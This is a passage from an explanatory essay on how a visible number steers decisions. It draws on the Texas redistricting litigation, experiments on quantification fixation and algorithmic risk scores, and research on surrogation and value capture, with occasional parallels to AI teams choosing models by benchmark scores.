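The majority also faulted the challengers for not producing an alternative map that met the party goal with a higher BVAP. Such a map would have shown that the state had another option, but not what Roberts would have drawn with the statistics window closed.

### A mapmaker who says he kept race off the screen

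In 2025 President Trump urged Texas to redraw its congressional districts to gain five Republican seats. The Justice Department then sent the state a letter objecting to four districts as "coalition districts", in which non-white voters are a majority but no single group is. The governor asked the legislature to respond to the letter. Adam Kincaid, an outside mapmaker whom the Republican National Committee had hired, drew nearly all of the new map.

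In *Memorandum Opinion and Order Granting Preliminary Injunction*, Jeffrey Brown (2025) wrote for a district court that blocked the map by two votes to one. According to the opinion, Kincaid's software came with the census's racial data, which he could display through a demographics tab, but he testified that he did not. Under questioning, he agreed that someone could colour the map by party and still watch a district's Hispanic share change in a box on the screen.

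Kincaid had many other numbers to watch. If Trump had won at least 60% of the 2024 vote in a Republican incumbent's district, Kincaid had to keep Trump's share there at 60% or more. Each of the five new seats had to be one that Trump had won by at least ten points and that Senator Ted Cruz had also won. Kincaid also tried to make districts more compact and to follow city and county lines.

A mapmaker who ignores race can still keep adjusting lines to reach a different number, as happened with these targets. Smith, in *Dissent from the Memorandum Opinion and Order Granting Preliminary Injunction*, describes how Kincaid put some Democratic precincts into District 5, which lowered its Republican support, and then added Anderson County to keep that support at 60% or above. Elsewhere he split the city of Addison so that a Republican's district office would stay in her district.

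Brown didn't believe that Kincaid had been blind to race, mainly because of the final racial makeup of three districts. The figures below are shares of the citizen voting-age population, which leaves out noncitizen adults.

| District | Group | 2021 map | 2025 map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Hispanic | 25.6% | 50.3% |
| 18 | Black | 38.8% | 50.5% |
| 30 | Black | 46.0% | 50.2% |

Brown allowed that this might happen once by accident, as it had when one of the challengers' own experts unintentionally drew a 50.1% Black district. But he thought three such accidents were very unlikely. The new majorities in Districts 9 and 18 also gave the Justice Department much of what it had asked for in a letter that Kincaid had seen in draft. District 22 went from just under half white to just over, but Brown attributed that 1.6-point change to chance.

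The strength of the three figures as evidence depends on how often people get such results without looking at race. Moon Duchin, an expert for the challengers, had a program generate hundreds of thousands of maps using no racial criterion, then kept about 40,000 that a Republican legislature might plausibly have passed. Brown took the comparison as further evidence that race explained the real map better than party did. Nothing else in these cases comes closer to estimating what a map would have looked like if nobody had used race, but the estimate depends on the program's rules. A real mapmaker may have orders to keep particular counties whole and to save particular offices, and maps generated without those constraints are not directly comparable.

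Smith, the dissenting judge, found Kincaid credible "in every respect". By 2025 Kincaid had party data down to the block, so splitting a precinct was no longer a sign that he had used race, as it had been with REDAPPL. Smith's account also offers a partisan explanation for District 30. Kincaid said he coloured the Dallas area by party and gathered precincts where Trump had won 20% of the vote or less. In a city where Black voters are overwhelmingly Democratic, that could easily produce a Black majority, though it doesn't explain why the majority was so slim.

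The most useful exchange was probably the one about District 9, because the lawyer was looking for a case where partisan and racial goals would require different lines. Kincaid agreed that he could have raised Trump's share there above 60% by swapping precincts with District 36. The lawyer asked whether this would have pushed the Hispanic share below 50%. Kincaid said it was possible but that he wasn't targeting that figure. His answer is inconclusive because his instructions required only a ten-point Trump win in a new seat.

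Brown also argued that legislators, who adopted the map, may have chosen it because of its racial percentages. This argument would hold even if Kincaid never saw a racial figure, because it concerns how legislators chose the map rather than how he drew it.

In December 2025, the Supreme Court let Texas use the map while the state appealed. The Court said that the district court had interpreted ambiguous evidence against the legislature and had failed to hold the lack of an alternative map against the challengers. It reversed the injunction in April 2026, but the justices worked from a written record, so the reversal is not independent evidence of what Kincaid had on his screen.

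### What hiding the number removes

People who challenge a map under the Voting Rights Act for diluting minority votes have to show that the minority group is large and compact enough to be a majority in a reasonably drawn district. They usually do this by drawing their own illustrative map. Since the Supreme Court decided *Louisiana v. Callais* in April 2026, they can't use race as a criterion when they draw it.

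Justice Thomas, concurring in the U.S. Supreme Court ruling on South Carolina, recounts that Louisiana added a second majority-minority district after being sued, and that a different group of voters then successfully sued because race had predominated in drawing it. He complained that the Court's rulings required states to consider race "just enough". A state in that position has an obvious reason to keep the racial percentages on screen while it draws districts.

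If the invented mapmaker were working for challengers today, she could not make her two swaps in order to raise BVAP. She would have to draw the district on other grounds and then check whether its BVAP passed 50%. She could also have a program draw 10,000 maps without racial data and then choose the one with the highest BVAP. Race would then determine her choice of map, even though it wasn't used to draw any of the lines.

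Hiding race does less than one might expect when votes track it closely. Take the original district and suppose that everyone votes, with 90% of Black residents and 35% of everyone else choosing Democrats. If b is the Black share, the Democratic share is

D = 0.90b + 0.35(1 − b) = 0.35 + 0.55b

The district's Democratic share starts at 61.4%, then rises to 62.3% after the first swap and 63.2% after the second. BVAP rises in step with it, so a mapmaker told to reach 62.5% Democratic would arrive at a 50% Black district even if her screen showed only votes.

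The link is never this exact in practice. Suppose the mapmaker could bring in either of two blocks of 2,000 adults, both 84.5% Democratic. One has 1,800 Black adults, and the other, next to a university, has 200. The blocks look identical if the screen shows only votes, but the first would raise BVAP by 1.6 points and the second would leave it at 48%. She can't tell them apart if race is hidden, which matters more in places with many white Democrats. If Kagan was right that Roberts used race because it predicted votes better than past elections did, closing the statistics window might have changed which people he moved.

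Hiding the racial figures might also have changed little, because he knew the area so well. In *Cooper v. Harris*, an earlier case that Brown relied on, a North Carolina mapmaker also claimed to have had only political data on his screen. The trial court disbelieved him and thought it didn't matter whether the racial figures were on the screen or "just fixed in his head". Hiding them should work best on a mapmaker who doesn't know the area. But she is also the most likely to split a neighbourhood without noticing, and hiding racial figures doesn't show her where the neighbourhoods are.

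### Causation in the court record

Court records are unusually good evidence of what mapmakers had available. Witnesses testify under oath about what the software could display and who set it up, and lawyers obtain earlier drafts and letters. Without the Texas litigation, few people would know that Johnson's compact 44% district came first, or that REDAPPL had finer data for race than for votes.

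However, the witnesses are also trying to win. When an earlier lawsuit challenged Texas's District 30 as a partisan gerrymander, state officials testified that race had been the primary consideration. When challengers later called it a racial gerrymander, officials testified that politics had predominated. If the evidence is unclear, courts rely on presumptions. In *Alexander*, the challengers lost if either race or politics could explain the lines. That rule may be sensible for judges who are wary of interfering with legislatures, but it means a state can win without the court finding that the displayed number had no effect.

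The sample is also skewed, because people sue over maps that look strange or cost them seats. The records therefore contain few mapmakers who had BVAP on screen and drew ordinary districts. Aiming for a racial percentage doesn't have to produce an oddly shaped district. The U.S. Supreme Court plurality mentions one compact California district that mapmakers had deliberately made majority-minority.

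A log of every move and of which windows were open would help show whether a mapmaker used the racial figures. If she kept undoing changes that lowered the Black voting-age population (BVAP), even when they didn't change the party figures, it would be hard to believe that she was ignoring the racial statistics. Measuring how much the display itself affected mapmakers' decisions would still require a randomised comparison, with the racial figures switched off for some of them.

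## Experiments on how a visible number changes a choice

Psychologists have run randomised comparisons of this kind, but with people choosing hotels, employees and charities, not with mapmakers. Participants earned nothing for favouring the option with the better number, so any difference between the groups came from the display.

*Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 experiments with more than 23,000 participants. The researchers preregistered all of them, recording their predictions and planned analysis before collecting the data. In the basic design, people choose between two options, each better than the other on one attribute. The researchers randomly choose which attribute to show as a number and show the other in words, icons or a bar. People tend to shift towards the option that is better on the numeric attribute. This effect, called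 quantification fixation, appeared in 20 of the experiments, and the remaining one tested a possible explanation.

In the hotel study, Hotel Milton cost $100 a night and had three stars, and Hotel Luxe cost $400 and had five. One group of 500 people saw the ratings as 3.0 and 5.0 and the prices as rows of cash symbols. Another 500 saw the prices in dollars and the ratings as rows of stars. Both groups knew that prices on the site ran from $100 to $500, so anyone could work out that four cash symbols out of five meant $400. In the first group, 51.6% chose Hotel Luxe, compared with 33.0% in the second.

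Icons may have exaggerated the effect, because the gap between $100 and $400 can feel wider than the gap between one symbol and four. Chang and colleagues therefore tried two other formats, and found the effect in both. For a choice between two interns, they gave one grade as a letter and the other as a range such as 93–97%, which most Americans know to be an A. For a choice of conference venue, they used words such as "excellent" and "moderate", with a key on the page that matched each word to its score.

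| Choice | Option counted | Chosen when its stronger attribute was a number | Chosen when its weaker attribute was a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | Better rated, dearer | 51.6% | 33.0% |
| Summer intern | Better management grade | 83.8% | 68.9% |
| Conference venue | Better connected | 78.0% | 60.8% |
| Worker to hire, for real pay | Better maths score | 66.5% | 54.5% |
| Charity, in person | Better finance score | 56.7% | 41.4% |
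| Charity, national US sample | Better finance score | 56.0% | 25.9% |

### What people choose when everything has the same format

A difference in choices between two mixed displays shows that format matters, but a baseline is needed to tell which display led people away from what they would otherwise have wanted. Chang and colleagues included two baselines in a study of 2,000 people deciding which of two software engineers to promote. Engineer A had a 95% chance of advancing through the ranks and a 70% chance of staying with the company. Engineer B's chances were 80% and 90%. The verbal versions used phrases such as "almost certain" and "likely" instead, again with a key.

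| Display | Share choosing A |
|---|---|
| Both attributes in numbers | 27.9% |
| Both attributes in words | 32.7% |
| Only advancement in numbers | 44.2% |
| Only retention in numbers | 21.8% |

The managers chose much the same way when every attribute had a number as when none did, and chance could explain the small difference. Compared with either case, giving a number to only one attribute shifted their choices toward whichever option the number favoured. The presence of numbers alone therefore doesn't explain the shift.

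In the hiring study, each participant hired a real online worker and earned five cents for every trivia question the worker had answered correctly. Participants couldn't see the trivia scores. They saw only each worker's results in a maths game and an angles game, one as a number and the other as a partly filled bar. Maths scores predicted trivia scores better than angles scores did. People who saw the maths score as a number earned 28 cents on average, and those who saw the angles score as a number earned 26 cents. The study had no version with both scores as bars, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from a misleading number and how much from a helpful one. But it does show that fixation on a number isn't always harmful, because it helps when the number describes the attribute that deserves more weight.

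Chang and colleagues also tested the charity choice outside the lab, with a Facebook and Instagram advert that invited people to vote on a $1,000 donation. They wanted 1,000 voters but got 236. The gap (48.3% to 35.6%) was similar in size to the earlier ones, but with so few voters it could be due to chance (p = 0.065).

### Why a number gets more weight

Chang and colleagues argue that numbers have an advantage because they are easy to compare. Subtracting 3.0 from 5.0 is easy, but working out how much better "excellent" is than "moderate" takes an extra step. If they are right, a number that is hard to compare should lose this advantage.

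One experiment tested whether numbers steer a choice less when they are harder to compare. People chose between two proposals for a city park, one more beneficial to the community and the other more efficient. One quality was shown in numbers and the other in bars. Some people saw scores of 75/100 and 25/100, while others saw the equivalent fractions 51/68 and 23/92. With the easy numbers, 84.1% chose the more beneficial park when benefit was numeric and 75.0% when efficiency was, a gap of about nine points. With the awkward numbers, the shares were 72.7% and 78.4%, a gap of almost six points in the other direction, as if people now preferred to compare the bars. A second experiment with different scores also found a weaker effect for awkward numbers.

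Similarly, in the national charity study, people who said they were comfortable with numbers showed more fixation, by about ten percentage points for each point on a six-point comfort scale. Their skill with numbers, measured by a short test, made no detectable difference. Mapmakers and AI developers probably feel more comfortable with numbers than most people, so they have no obvious protection against fixation.

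Chang and colleagues tested whether people take a number as a hint about what matters. If a website gives an exact price, people might reasonably infer that price is important, and giving it more weight would be sensible rather than biased. The researchers asked 500 people whether cost or distance mattered more in choosing a restaurant. *Supplementary Materials for “Does counting change what counts?”* explains that these people saw only a blank template. One group saw the cost as "$XX" and the distance as a row of empty footprints, while the other saw the distance as "XX minutes" and the cost as a row of empty cash symbols. Cost mattered more to 72.4% of the first group and 76.4% of the second. If people took the number as a hint, the first group's figure should have been higher, though the difference is small and may well be chance. When other people actually chose between restaurants, the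 format moved their choices by 26 points.

This is decent evidence against a conscious inference about importance, although the test was fairly crude. Participants weren't making a choice, and anyone who still ranked cost first, but by a narrower margin, would have given the same answer as before. Chang and colleagues also leave open whether people trust numeric information more. The result is only weak evidence against Ridgway's older point that workers read a measure as a definition of what is important in the job. The restaurant template didn't come from a boss, but when a manager installs a dashboard, the choice of what to put on it does tell the staff something about what is important.

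Other explanations had less support. Replacing exact prices with ranges such as $25–$45 didn't remove the effect, so false precision is unlikely to be the cause. A ten-second delay before choosing didn't remove the effect either. People remembered numeric attributes slightly better (93.3% correct against 91.7%), but the difference in memory didn't predict what they chose.

All of these experiments displayed both attributes in some form. The invented mapmaker's screen shows a figure for BVAP and nothing for neighbourhoods, a greater imbalance than any Chang and colleagues tested. Their data don't establish a larger effect in that case, though it would be natural to expect one.

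### A risk score and the aims beside it

Bail decisions are closer to the mapmaker's situation. A judge may have a score for the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again, but no number for the defendant's liberty or the job he may lose in jail. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) tested whether such a score makes people weigh risk more heavily against everything else.

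A score can change a decision in two ways that are hard to tell apart. It can change someone's estimate of the risk, which is its purpose, or it can change how much weight they give to a given risk. If a woman sees a score of 60% and detains a man she would otherwise have released, either could be the reason. Asking her for an estimate as well as a decision may not show which, because the question would itself draw her attention to risk.

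So Green and Chen split the two tasks between different people. They recruited online participants and analysed 2,140 of them, half on bail cases and half on government loans for home improvements. Some participants saw a score and some didn't. Within each group, a quarter estimated the risk for each person and the rest decided whether to detain the defendant or refuse the loan. The score was a percentage in steps of ten, with no recommendation attached. Green and Chen averaged the estimates for each defendant or applicant and used the average as the risk that the deciders perceived. Then they fitted a model that, leaving out its adjustments for repeated measurements, looks like this:

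log-odds of refusal = a + br + cs + drs

Here r is the perceived risk in tens of percentage points, and s is 1 if the score was displayed and 0 otherwise. "Refusal" covers both detention and turning down a loan. If the score only changes people's estimates, c and d should both be zero, because two people who perceive the same risk would then make the same decision. A positive c means that people are more wary at every level of risk when the score is displayed, and a positive d means that each increase in perceived risk affects their decision more.

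In the loan cases, c was 0.74, which roughly doubles the odds of refusal, and d was close to zero. An applicant with a perceived risk of 30% had an 8.7% chance of refusal without the score and an 18.8% chance with it. In the bail cases, c was −1.14 and d was 0.27. These two effects cancel at a perceived risk of about 42%, so the score made people more lenient below that point and harsher above it.

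Whether the loan applicants were worse off depends on the comparison. The score cut the average estimate of their risk from 38.5% to 24.3% and made the estimates more accurate. Green and Chen ran simulations to see what would have followed if people had kept weighing risk as before:

| Simulated condition | Loans refused |
|---|---|
| No score | 22.2% |
| Score changes estimates only | 14.9% |
| Score changes estimates and weights | 23.2% |

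Green and Chen emphasise the 8.3-point gap between the last two rows. Displacement, though, depends on the comparison with no score, which shows a loss of one point. The rate in the actual decisions rose by about the same amount, from 22.1% to 23.1%, which could be chance. So the score itself did applicants little harm, but the change in weights removed the whole benefit that better information could have brought them.

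In the bail experiment, the change in weights reduced detention by 4.9 percentage points for white defendants and 3.0 for Black defendants. But the gap between the groups grew from 5.6 to 7.5 points, because the score made participants harsher at higher perceived risks, which were more common among Black defendants. An overall detention rate would show the reduction but not the wider gap. Participants didn't seem to notice these effects. Those who had seen the score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who hadn't.

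A weakness in the design is that the estimators could earn up to a dollar for accuracy, which gave them a reason to use the score, while the deciders had no such bonus. If the deciders relied less on the score, their private estimates may have stayed closer to the old 38.5%, which could explain the nearly unchanged refusal rate without any change in weights. This probably isn't the full explanation, because applicants whose estimated risk fell further also tended to fare better in the decisions. But the size of the change in weights depends on inferring the deciders' risk estimates, which nobody asked them for.

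### Judges who see a score

Green and Chen's participants were lay people who spent about 19 minutes on the task. Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomised trial with real judicial officers from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) was among the first analyses of that trial. At a first hearing, an officer called a commissioner decides whether to release someone on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to set cash bail. In a random half of the hearings, the commissioner received the Public Safety Assessment and a recommendation. The assessment gave scores from 1 to 6 for the risk of new crime and the risk of missing court, and a warning flag for violence.

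The final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), found modest shifts towards the recommendations. Among people with a score of 5 for new crime, 58% received a signature bond when the commissioner didn't have the assessment and 45% when the commissioner did. Most of the difference was offset by an increase in low cash bail ($500 or less), from 19% to 30%.

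The consequences hardly changed. About 28% of people in the first group and 27% in the second were involved in new criminal activity before their cases ended. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness showed no significant differences either. As far as the trial could measure, the aims that the score left out were met about as well with it as without it, which fits neglect better than displacement. The trial may still have missed some harms. A family that borrows $500 to get someone out the same evening is burdened by the debt, even if the number of days in jail stays the same.

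Displayed scores could still do harm in other settings. Danser and colleagues suspect that this score separated high-risk from low-risk people poorly, and they estimate that only about 5% of those arrested would behave differently depending on the type of bail. Even a large shift in decisions might therefore not have changed the outcomes.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, looked at interim data on 1,891 first arrests and found that the judge agreed with the AI recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it. The judge still went against it in more than a quarter of those cases, usually to be more lenient. Seeing the recommendation didn't make the judge's decisions more accurate. Relying on the recommendations alone would have done worse, mainly by imposing cash bail on people who would have stayed out of trouble without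 it.

Because the commissioners received the scores and the recommendation together, the trial doesn't show which of them caused the shift. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides* describes this as a common obstacle and turns to Kentucky, where judges already had risk scores when, in June 2011, the state began to recommend against money bail for defendants below a cut-off. The economist Albright used this change to test two theories. If a recommendation matters only as information about risk, it should change nothing, since the judges already had that information. If it also protects judges from blame when a release goes wrong, they should become more lenient below the cut-off. Albright compared cases on both sides of the cut-off, before and after the change, and found that judges did become more lenient where the recommendation applied.

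So a recommendation can work as a mild incentive even without a bonus, because a judge who follows it can partly blame it if the decision turns out badly. An AI team may have the same motive for shipping the checkpoint with the higher score, since "it scored best" is easier to defend than "our tester liked the other one". An experiment with anonymous volunteers leaves out this motive because the volunteers don't have to justify their choices to anyone.

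Judges can also ignore most of the risk assessments they receive. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), a legal organisation, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants in Kentucky rose from 63% to 67% after the state made risk assessment mandatory, but would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendations. In *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025) were able to compare cases just before and just after the change in a large Texas county because it introduced risk assessment overnight. Bonds that required no money rose by 6.5% and pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, but neither effect lasted more than two months.

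### Numbers that change while someone acts

A judge receives a score once per case, whereas REDAPPL, the program the Texas mapmakers used, gave them a new figure after every move. An experiment with shower meters is closer to the mapmakers' situation. In *Overcoming Salience Bias*, Tiefenbeck and colleagues (2018) put small meters in the showers of Swiss households. Some meters showed the water and energy used so far during each shower, while those in the control group showed only the temperature. Over about two months, the live figures cut energy use per shower by 22%. The households that had used the most at the start saved the most.

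Those households paid for their own hot water, so they may have been partly motivated by saving money. In a later trial, many of the same researchers put the meters in hotel rooms, where guests pay nothing extra for a long shower, and energy use still fell by about 11%. The guests hadn't volunteered for an energy study either. This is probably the clearest example of a live number changing what people do without any reward.

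The timing seems important. A monthly bill arrives too late for anyone to link the total to a particular five minutes in the shower. With a running count, someone can turn off the tap and see the figure stop. Similarly, a mapmaker can undo a move as soon as BVAP drops. But the shower trials had one main aim, and most people who noticed the display probably had nothing against saving energy. We also can't tell from the fall in energy use whether anyone got out before they were properly rinsed. The trials are therefore much better evidence that live numbers steer people than that such numbers displace other aims.

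### From a few minutes to many months

Most of Chang and colleagues' participants made one choice in about two minutes, for 32 cents. A mapmaker or an AI developer knows far more about the work and may look at the same number for months.

Expertise may weaken the effect, but it isn't a reliable defence. In the court studies, professionals often overrode the recommendations, and in the Texas county the change wore off. However, judges have a particular reason to resist a risk score, because other people introduced it. Green and Chen cite fieldwork in which judges disliked the idea that such tools might replace or monitor them. A mapmaker, by contrast, usually wants the figure. In the South Carolina case somebody had chosen to put the racial statistics on the screen, and an AI team typically picks its own tests. Green and Chen also cite research in which financial professionals were more prone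 than lay people to some related biases.

A mapmaker's moves also all end up in the same map, so slight tilts can add up in a way they don't across a judge's separate cases. Suppose a mapmaker faces 200 close calls and the display tips only one in twenty of them towards a higher BVAP. That makes ten extra moves in the same direction. If each adds 0.1 points, the district gains one point of BVAP, and it may also have ten more odd corners. A tilt of one choice in twenty would be hard to detect in an experiment without thousands of participants.

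Months of use may also change how people respond to a number, and a short experiment like Chang and colleagues' cannot show this. People may learn to discount a number after it misleads them a few times, or they may come to treat it as the aim itself, which researchers call surrogation.

Even the Dane County trial, which ran for two and a half years, is poorly suited to detecting slow changes like these. It randomised hearings, so the same commissioner could see the scores in one hearing and not in the next. If months of looking at scores had taught a commissioner to pay more attention to prior arrests, that habit would have affected both kinds of hearing, and comparing them would not have revealed it. Ben-Michael and colleagues have to assume that one case doesn't influence another in this way. To measure such a habit, researchers would have to randomise commissioners rather than hearings,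 giving some the scores for a year and others none, and compare their decisions.

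## When people treat the measure as the aim

Surrogation goes further than giving a number too much weight. People who surrogate stop thinking of the number as a sign of something else.

Suppose a shop manager's company wants loyal customers and tracks loyalty with a monthly satisfaction survey. One month the score jumps from 7.8 to 8.6, and she learns that head office sent the survey with a £10 voucher. If she merely gives numbers too much weight, she'll probably discount the jump, though perhaps not by enough. If she has surrogated, she'll be delighted with the 8.6 and may ask for more vouchers.

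A manager may also ask for more vouchers because her bonus depends on the score, even though she knows they don't make anyone loyal. Greed and confusion look the same to an observer, but the difference matters to anyone who wants to change her behaviour, because a reminder of what the survey is for might help if she is confused but not if she is greedy.

### What the surrogation experiments found

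Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, proposed the term "surrogation" and explained the behaviour by attribute substitution, an idea from psychology. When people face a hard question, they often answer an easier one without noticing. For example, they may answer "What did we score?" in place of "How loyal are our customers?" Choi and colleagues predicted that people would surrogate most when their pay depended on a single measure of a strategic aim, and less when it depended on several. Two experiments supported both predictions.

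Using several measures may help because they sometimes conflict. If the survey score rises while repeat purchases fall, the manager has to ask what each is supposed to show. But once repeat purchases also count towards her bonus, even a cynical manager has a reason to care about them, so a better decision could come from clearer thinking or from the change in pay incentives. To separate the two, researchers can study a decision that doesn't affect the bonus, or remove the bonus.

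*Surrogation*, a paper on measurement and mental effort, reports that the presence of a measure was enough to make managers treat it as the aim, even when no pay depended on it, so the pursuit of pay can't explain the effect. The finding also supports Ridgway's old claim about measures that managers introduce purely for information. It suggests that the invented mapmaker, who gets no bonus for reaching 50%, could still come to see 50% as her aim.

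The same paper offers evidence that surrogation takes less mental effort than keeping the measure and the aim apart. Sometimes it also does little harm. A cook who treats the reading on the oven dial as the oven's temperature is rarely wrong by enough to ruin dinner. Surrogation does harm when the measure and the aim favor different choices, as they may have when Texas raised the Black share of District 18.

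Taking part in choosing the strategy seems to reduce surrogation. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013), in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, found that managers who chose the strategy surrogated less. To their surprise, they did not find this effect from deliberation alone. They conclude that making the choice appears to be both necessary and sufficient to reduce surrogation. "Necessary" seems too strong, since failing to find an effect of deliberation doesn't prove that there is none, and other things might also work. Still, the result should worry organisations that hold long consultations and then announce a decision the leadership made alone.

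Choosing a measure is different from choosing the aim it stands for, so an AI team that picks its own benchmarks can take little reassurance from the 2013 result.

To study why measures are so easy to think with, Black, Kirwan and colleagues (2024), in *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*, recorded brain activity while people read phrases describing measures and phrases describing strategies. Brain regions that respond more to concrete words such as "table" than to abstract ones such as "justice" also responded more to the measures than to the strategies. Regions that respond less to concrete words showed the opposite pattern. This suggests that people process a measure, such as a survey score, as more concrete than the aim it stands for, such as customer loyalty.

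Black and colleagues also found that greater brain activity and longer response times went with less surrogation. They take this as evidence that thinking harder reduces surrogation. They may be right, but people who already see the difference between a score and an aim have more to think about, so their slower responses could result from not surrogating. Making people wait is unlikely to be enough, since a ten-second delay didn't remove quantification fixation.

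A more flexible measurement system can also make managers less prone to surrogate, though apparently only in some conditions. *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023) describes a two-by-two experiment on product innovation that tested this effect and whether it depends on how fast the business environment changes. Flexibility reduced surrogation when the environment was more dynamic and when investing in one thing meant giving up another. This makes sense if managers need a reason to question a measure. In a fast-changing market, last year's measure soon looks out of date, and a flexible system lets them change it. In a stable market, they may leave it alone and forget why they chose it.

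### When the aim itself changes

The shop manager who has surrogated still wants loyal customers but is wrong about whether she is getting them. If someone showed her that the score had risen while loyal customers were leaving, she would probably change course. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen writes about people who wouldn't change course on such evidence, because they have stopped wanting what the measure was meant to track.

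In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) uses that term for cases that meet three conditions. First, a person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Second, they are in a setting, often an institution, that presents an explicit version of some value, usually a simplified or numerical one. Third, that version comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life, without their adapting it to fit themselves.

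Nguyen opens with a relative's holiday in Europe with two old friends who wore Fitbits. The friends wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they were short of their daily goal. Nguyen guesses that they followed the step count because it was clearer and had no "Artbit or Friendbit" to compete with it, and that they never decided steps mattered more than art or friendship. The anecdote is second-hand, and the friends may just have disliked opera, but most people have probably met someone like them.

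People can use a number as a rough guide without value capture. Someone might aim for 10,000 steps a day, then ask after three months whether she feels any healthier, and drop the target if she doesn't. She is still judging the target by her own idea of health. It would be value capture if she kept to the target even while it ruined her knees.

Capture can also happen without changing what people say they value. An academic may sincerely say that he cares about truth, yet judge each of his papers by its citations. Nguyen calls this application capture, because people substitute the metric for the value when they apply it to a case. An AI team could easily do the same if everyone on it says they want an honest and useful model, but they decide every release by the average benchmark score. Application capture is very close to surrogation, and an observer often couldn't tell the two apart from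 behaviour alone.

Nguyen thinks that whole governments can be captured too, and takes an example from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry. The committee behind the Human Development Index published it with a long report on how complicated quality of life is, and warned that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and became very invested in their rank, although no money or penalty depended on it. This shows that capture doesn't require formal rewards. But a minister can still boast about moving up six places, so the example leaves open whether governments would care about a rank that nobody else could see.

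### How law schools changed to suit a ranking

The most detailed case in Nguyen's paper comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied the *US News & World Report* law school rankings in their book *Engines of Anxiety*. By their account, there were no such rankings before the magazine began publishing them. Law schools had different missions, with some concentrating on academic research, some on preparing students for corporate work, and others on serving the local community or underrepresented groups. Applicants read about the schools, talked to people and visited, and often had to work out what they wanted from a legal career as they did so.

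The rankings put all these schools on one list, based mainly on entering students' grades and admission test scores and on graduates' employment rate. A school got no credit for serving poor people in its own city. If it kept to that mission, it usually fell in the rankings and then quickly lost donations and applicants. Espeland and Sauder report that most schools have since abandoned their original missions and changed their admissions and teaching to rank higher.

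A school could abandon its mission this way without anyone voting to do so. Suppose a school founded to train lawyers for rural areas has one scholarship left and two applicants. One scored 172 out of 180 on the admission test and wants to join a big firm. The other scored 158 and plans to go home to a county with no lawyer. The first applicant would raise the school's average score, which doesn't reflect the county's need for a lawyer. If the school chooses the higher score for about thirty scholarships a year, it will have abandoned its mission within a few classes, even though its stated mission may not have changed.

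A rank also differs from a score because one school can rise only if another falls. If every dean sensibly moves scholarship money towards applicants with high test scores, the schools may all end up roughly where they started, and the rural counties will have fewer lawyers.

Nguyen thinks the applicants are the clear example of value capture. Espeland and Sauder studied online discussions among prospective students and found that most of them seemed to care about the rankings directly. They assumed that the point was to get into the "best" school, and that the list determined which school that was. Nguyen doesn't claim the same of the deans, who faced a real threat to their budgets and may have gone along with the rankings without changing their minds about what a law school is for.

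This evidence is weaker than Nguyen suggests. Employers read the rankings too, so an applicant who wants a good job has a reason to follow them even if she thinks the formula is silly. Advice to "go to the higher-ranked school" could be a sign of capture, or it could be decent careers advice. People who discuss law schools online may also care more about rank than other applicants do. A better test would involve two schools that employers treat alike, where the one ranked three places lower suits the applicant better. If she still picked the higher-ranked one, her career prospects would not explain the choice.

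There is a stronger case that the rankings displaced the schools' old missions. Schools pursued them less after the rankings appeared, and the rankings could plausibly have caused this, because schools that dropped lost money and applicants. But tuition fees and the market for lawyers could also have pushed schools away from community work over the same years. Because the list covered the whole field, it's hard to find schools that show what would have happened without it.

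### Why clear numbers are attractive

Institutions like to use numbers partly because people elsewhere can understand them without local knowledge. Nguyen takes this point from the historian Theodore Porter, who describes how people in England once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than in a desert. If a king gave each soldier a hide, they could all feed a family, but if he gave each of them ten acres, some would do well and others would starve. However, only someone who knew the local soil and weather could say how big a hide was, while a distant official could check an acre.

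A judge who has never been to Dallas can read the mapmaker's 50.2% and compare it with a figure from Alabama, much as an outsider can compare land measured in acres. But to find out whether a group of streets forms a community, an outsider has to ask people who live there, much as with the hide.

This explains why an institution would want such numbers. Nguyen suggests that individuals come to care about them partly because familiarity makes numbers believable. People are more willing to accept a claim if it is easy to take in, and even a more legible font helps. Nearly everyone is familiar with numbers, so people may trust them more than the method behind them warrants. He also thinks that metrics offer some of the pleasure of games. A player knows exactly what she is trying to do and how well she has done it, which is rarely true of a parent or a teacher. People who share a metric with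 their colleagues also no longer have to explain themselves to them. A researcher can say she published in a top-ten journal without further argument, but she might need an hour to show that she finally understood the problem.

Scores are enjoyable in games but make many people miserable at work. *The Score by C. Thi Nguyen*, a set of reading notes, presents this contrast as the central puzzle of Nguyen's 2026 book, *The Score*. Part of the answer is that an employee can't easily opt out, as a player can. Players can also keep the goal of a game separate from their purpose in playing it. Someone may try as hard as she can to win at cards, lose, and still have a lovely evening with her friends. Penguin Random House's *The Score* quotes a review saying that Nguyen thinks games can teach people this distinction.

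Nguyen's book opens with his own career. According to 99% Invisible's *The Score*, nobody told him to care about rankings in philosophy, but everyone around him talked in those terms, and he began to assume that success meant climbing the list. He became so bored with his own writing that after ten years he nearly left the profession. He then gave up on the metrics and wrote about what made him curious. His boredom was a sign of capture, and his case shows that capture can be reversed.

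### Why Nguyen thinks the ends suffer

The boredom matters to Nguyen's argument, which builds on the work of another philosopher, Elijah Millgram. People mostly find their particular goals by trial, rather than deducing them from a general theory of the good life. They live with a goal for a while, notice whether they feel absorbed or listless, and then adjust it.

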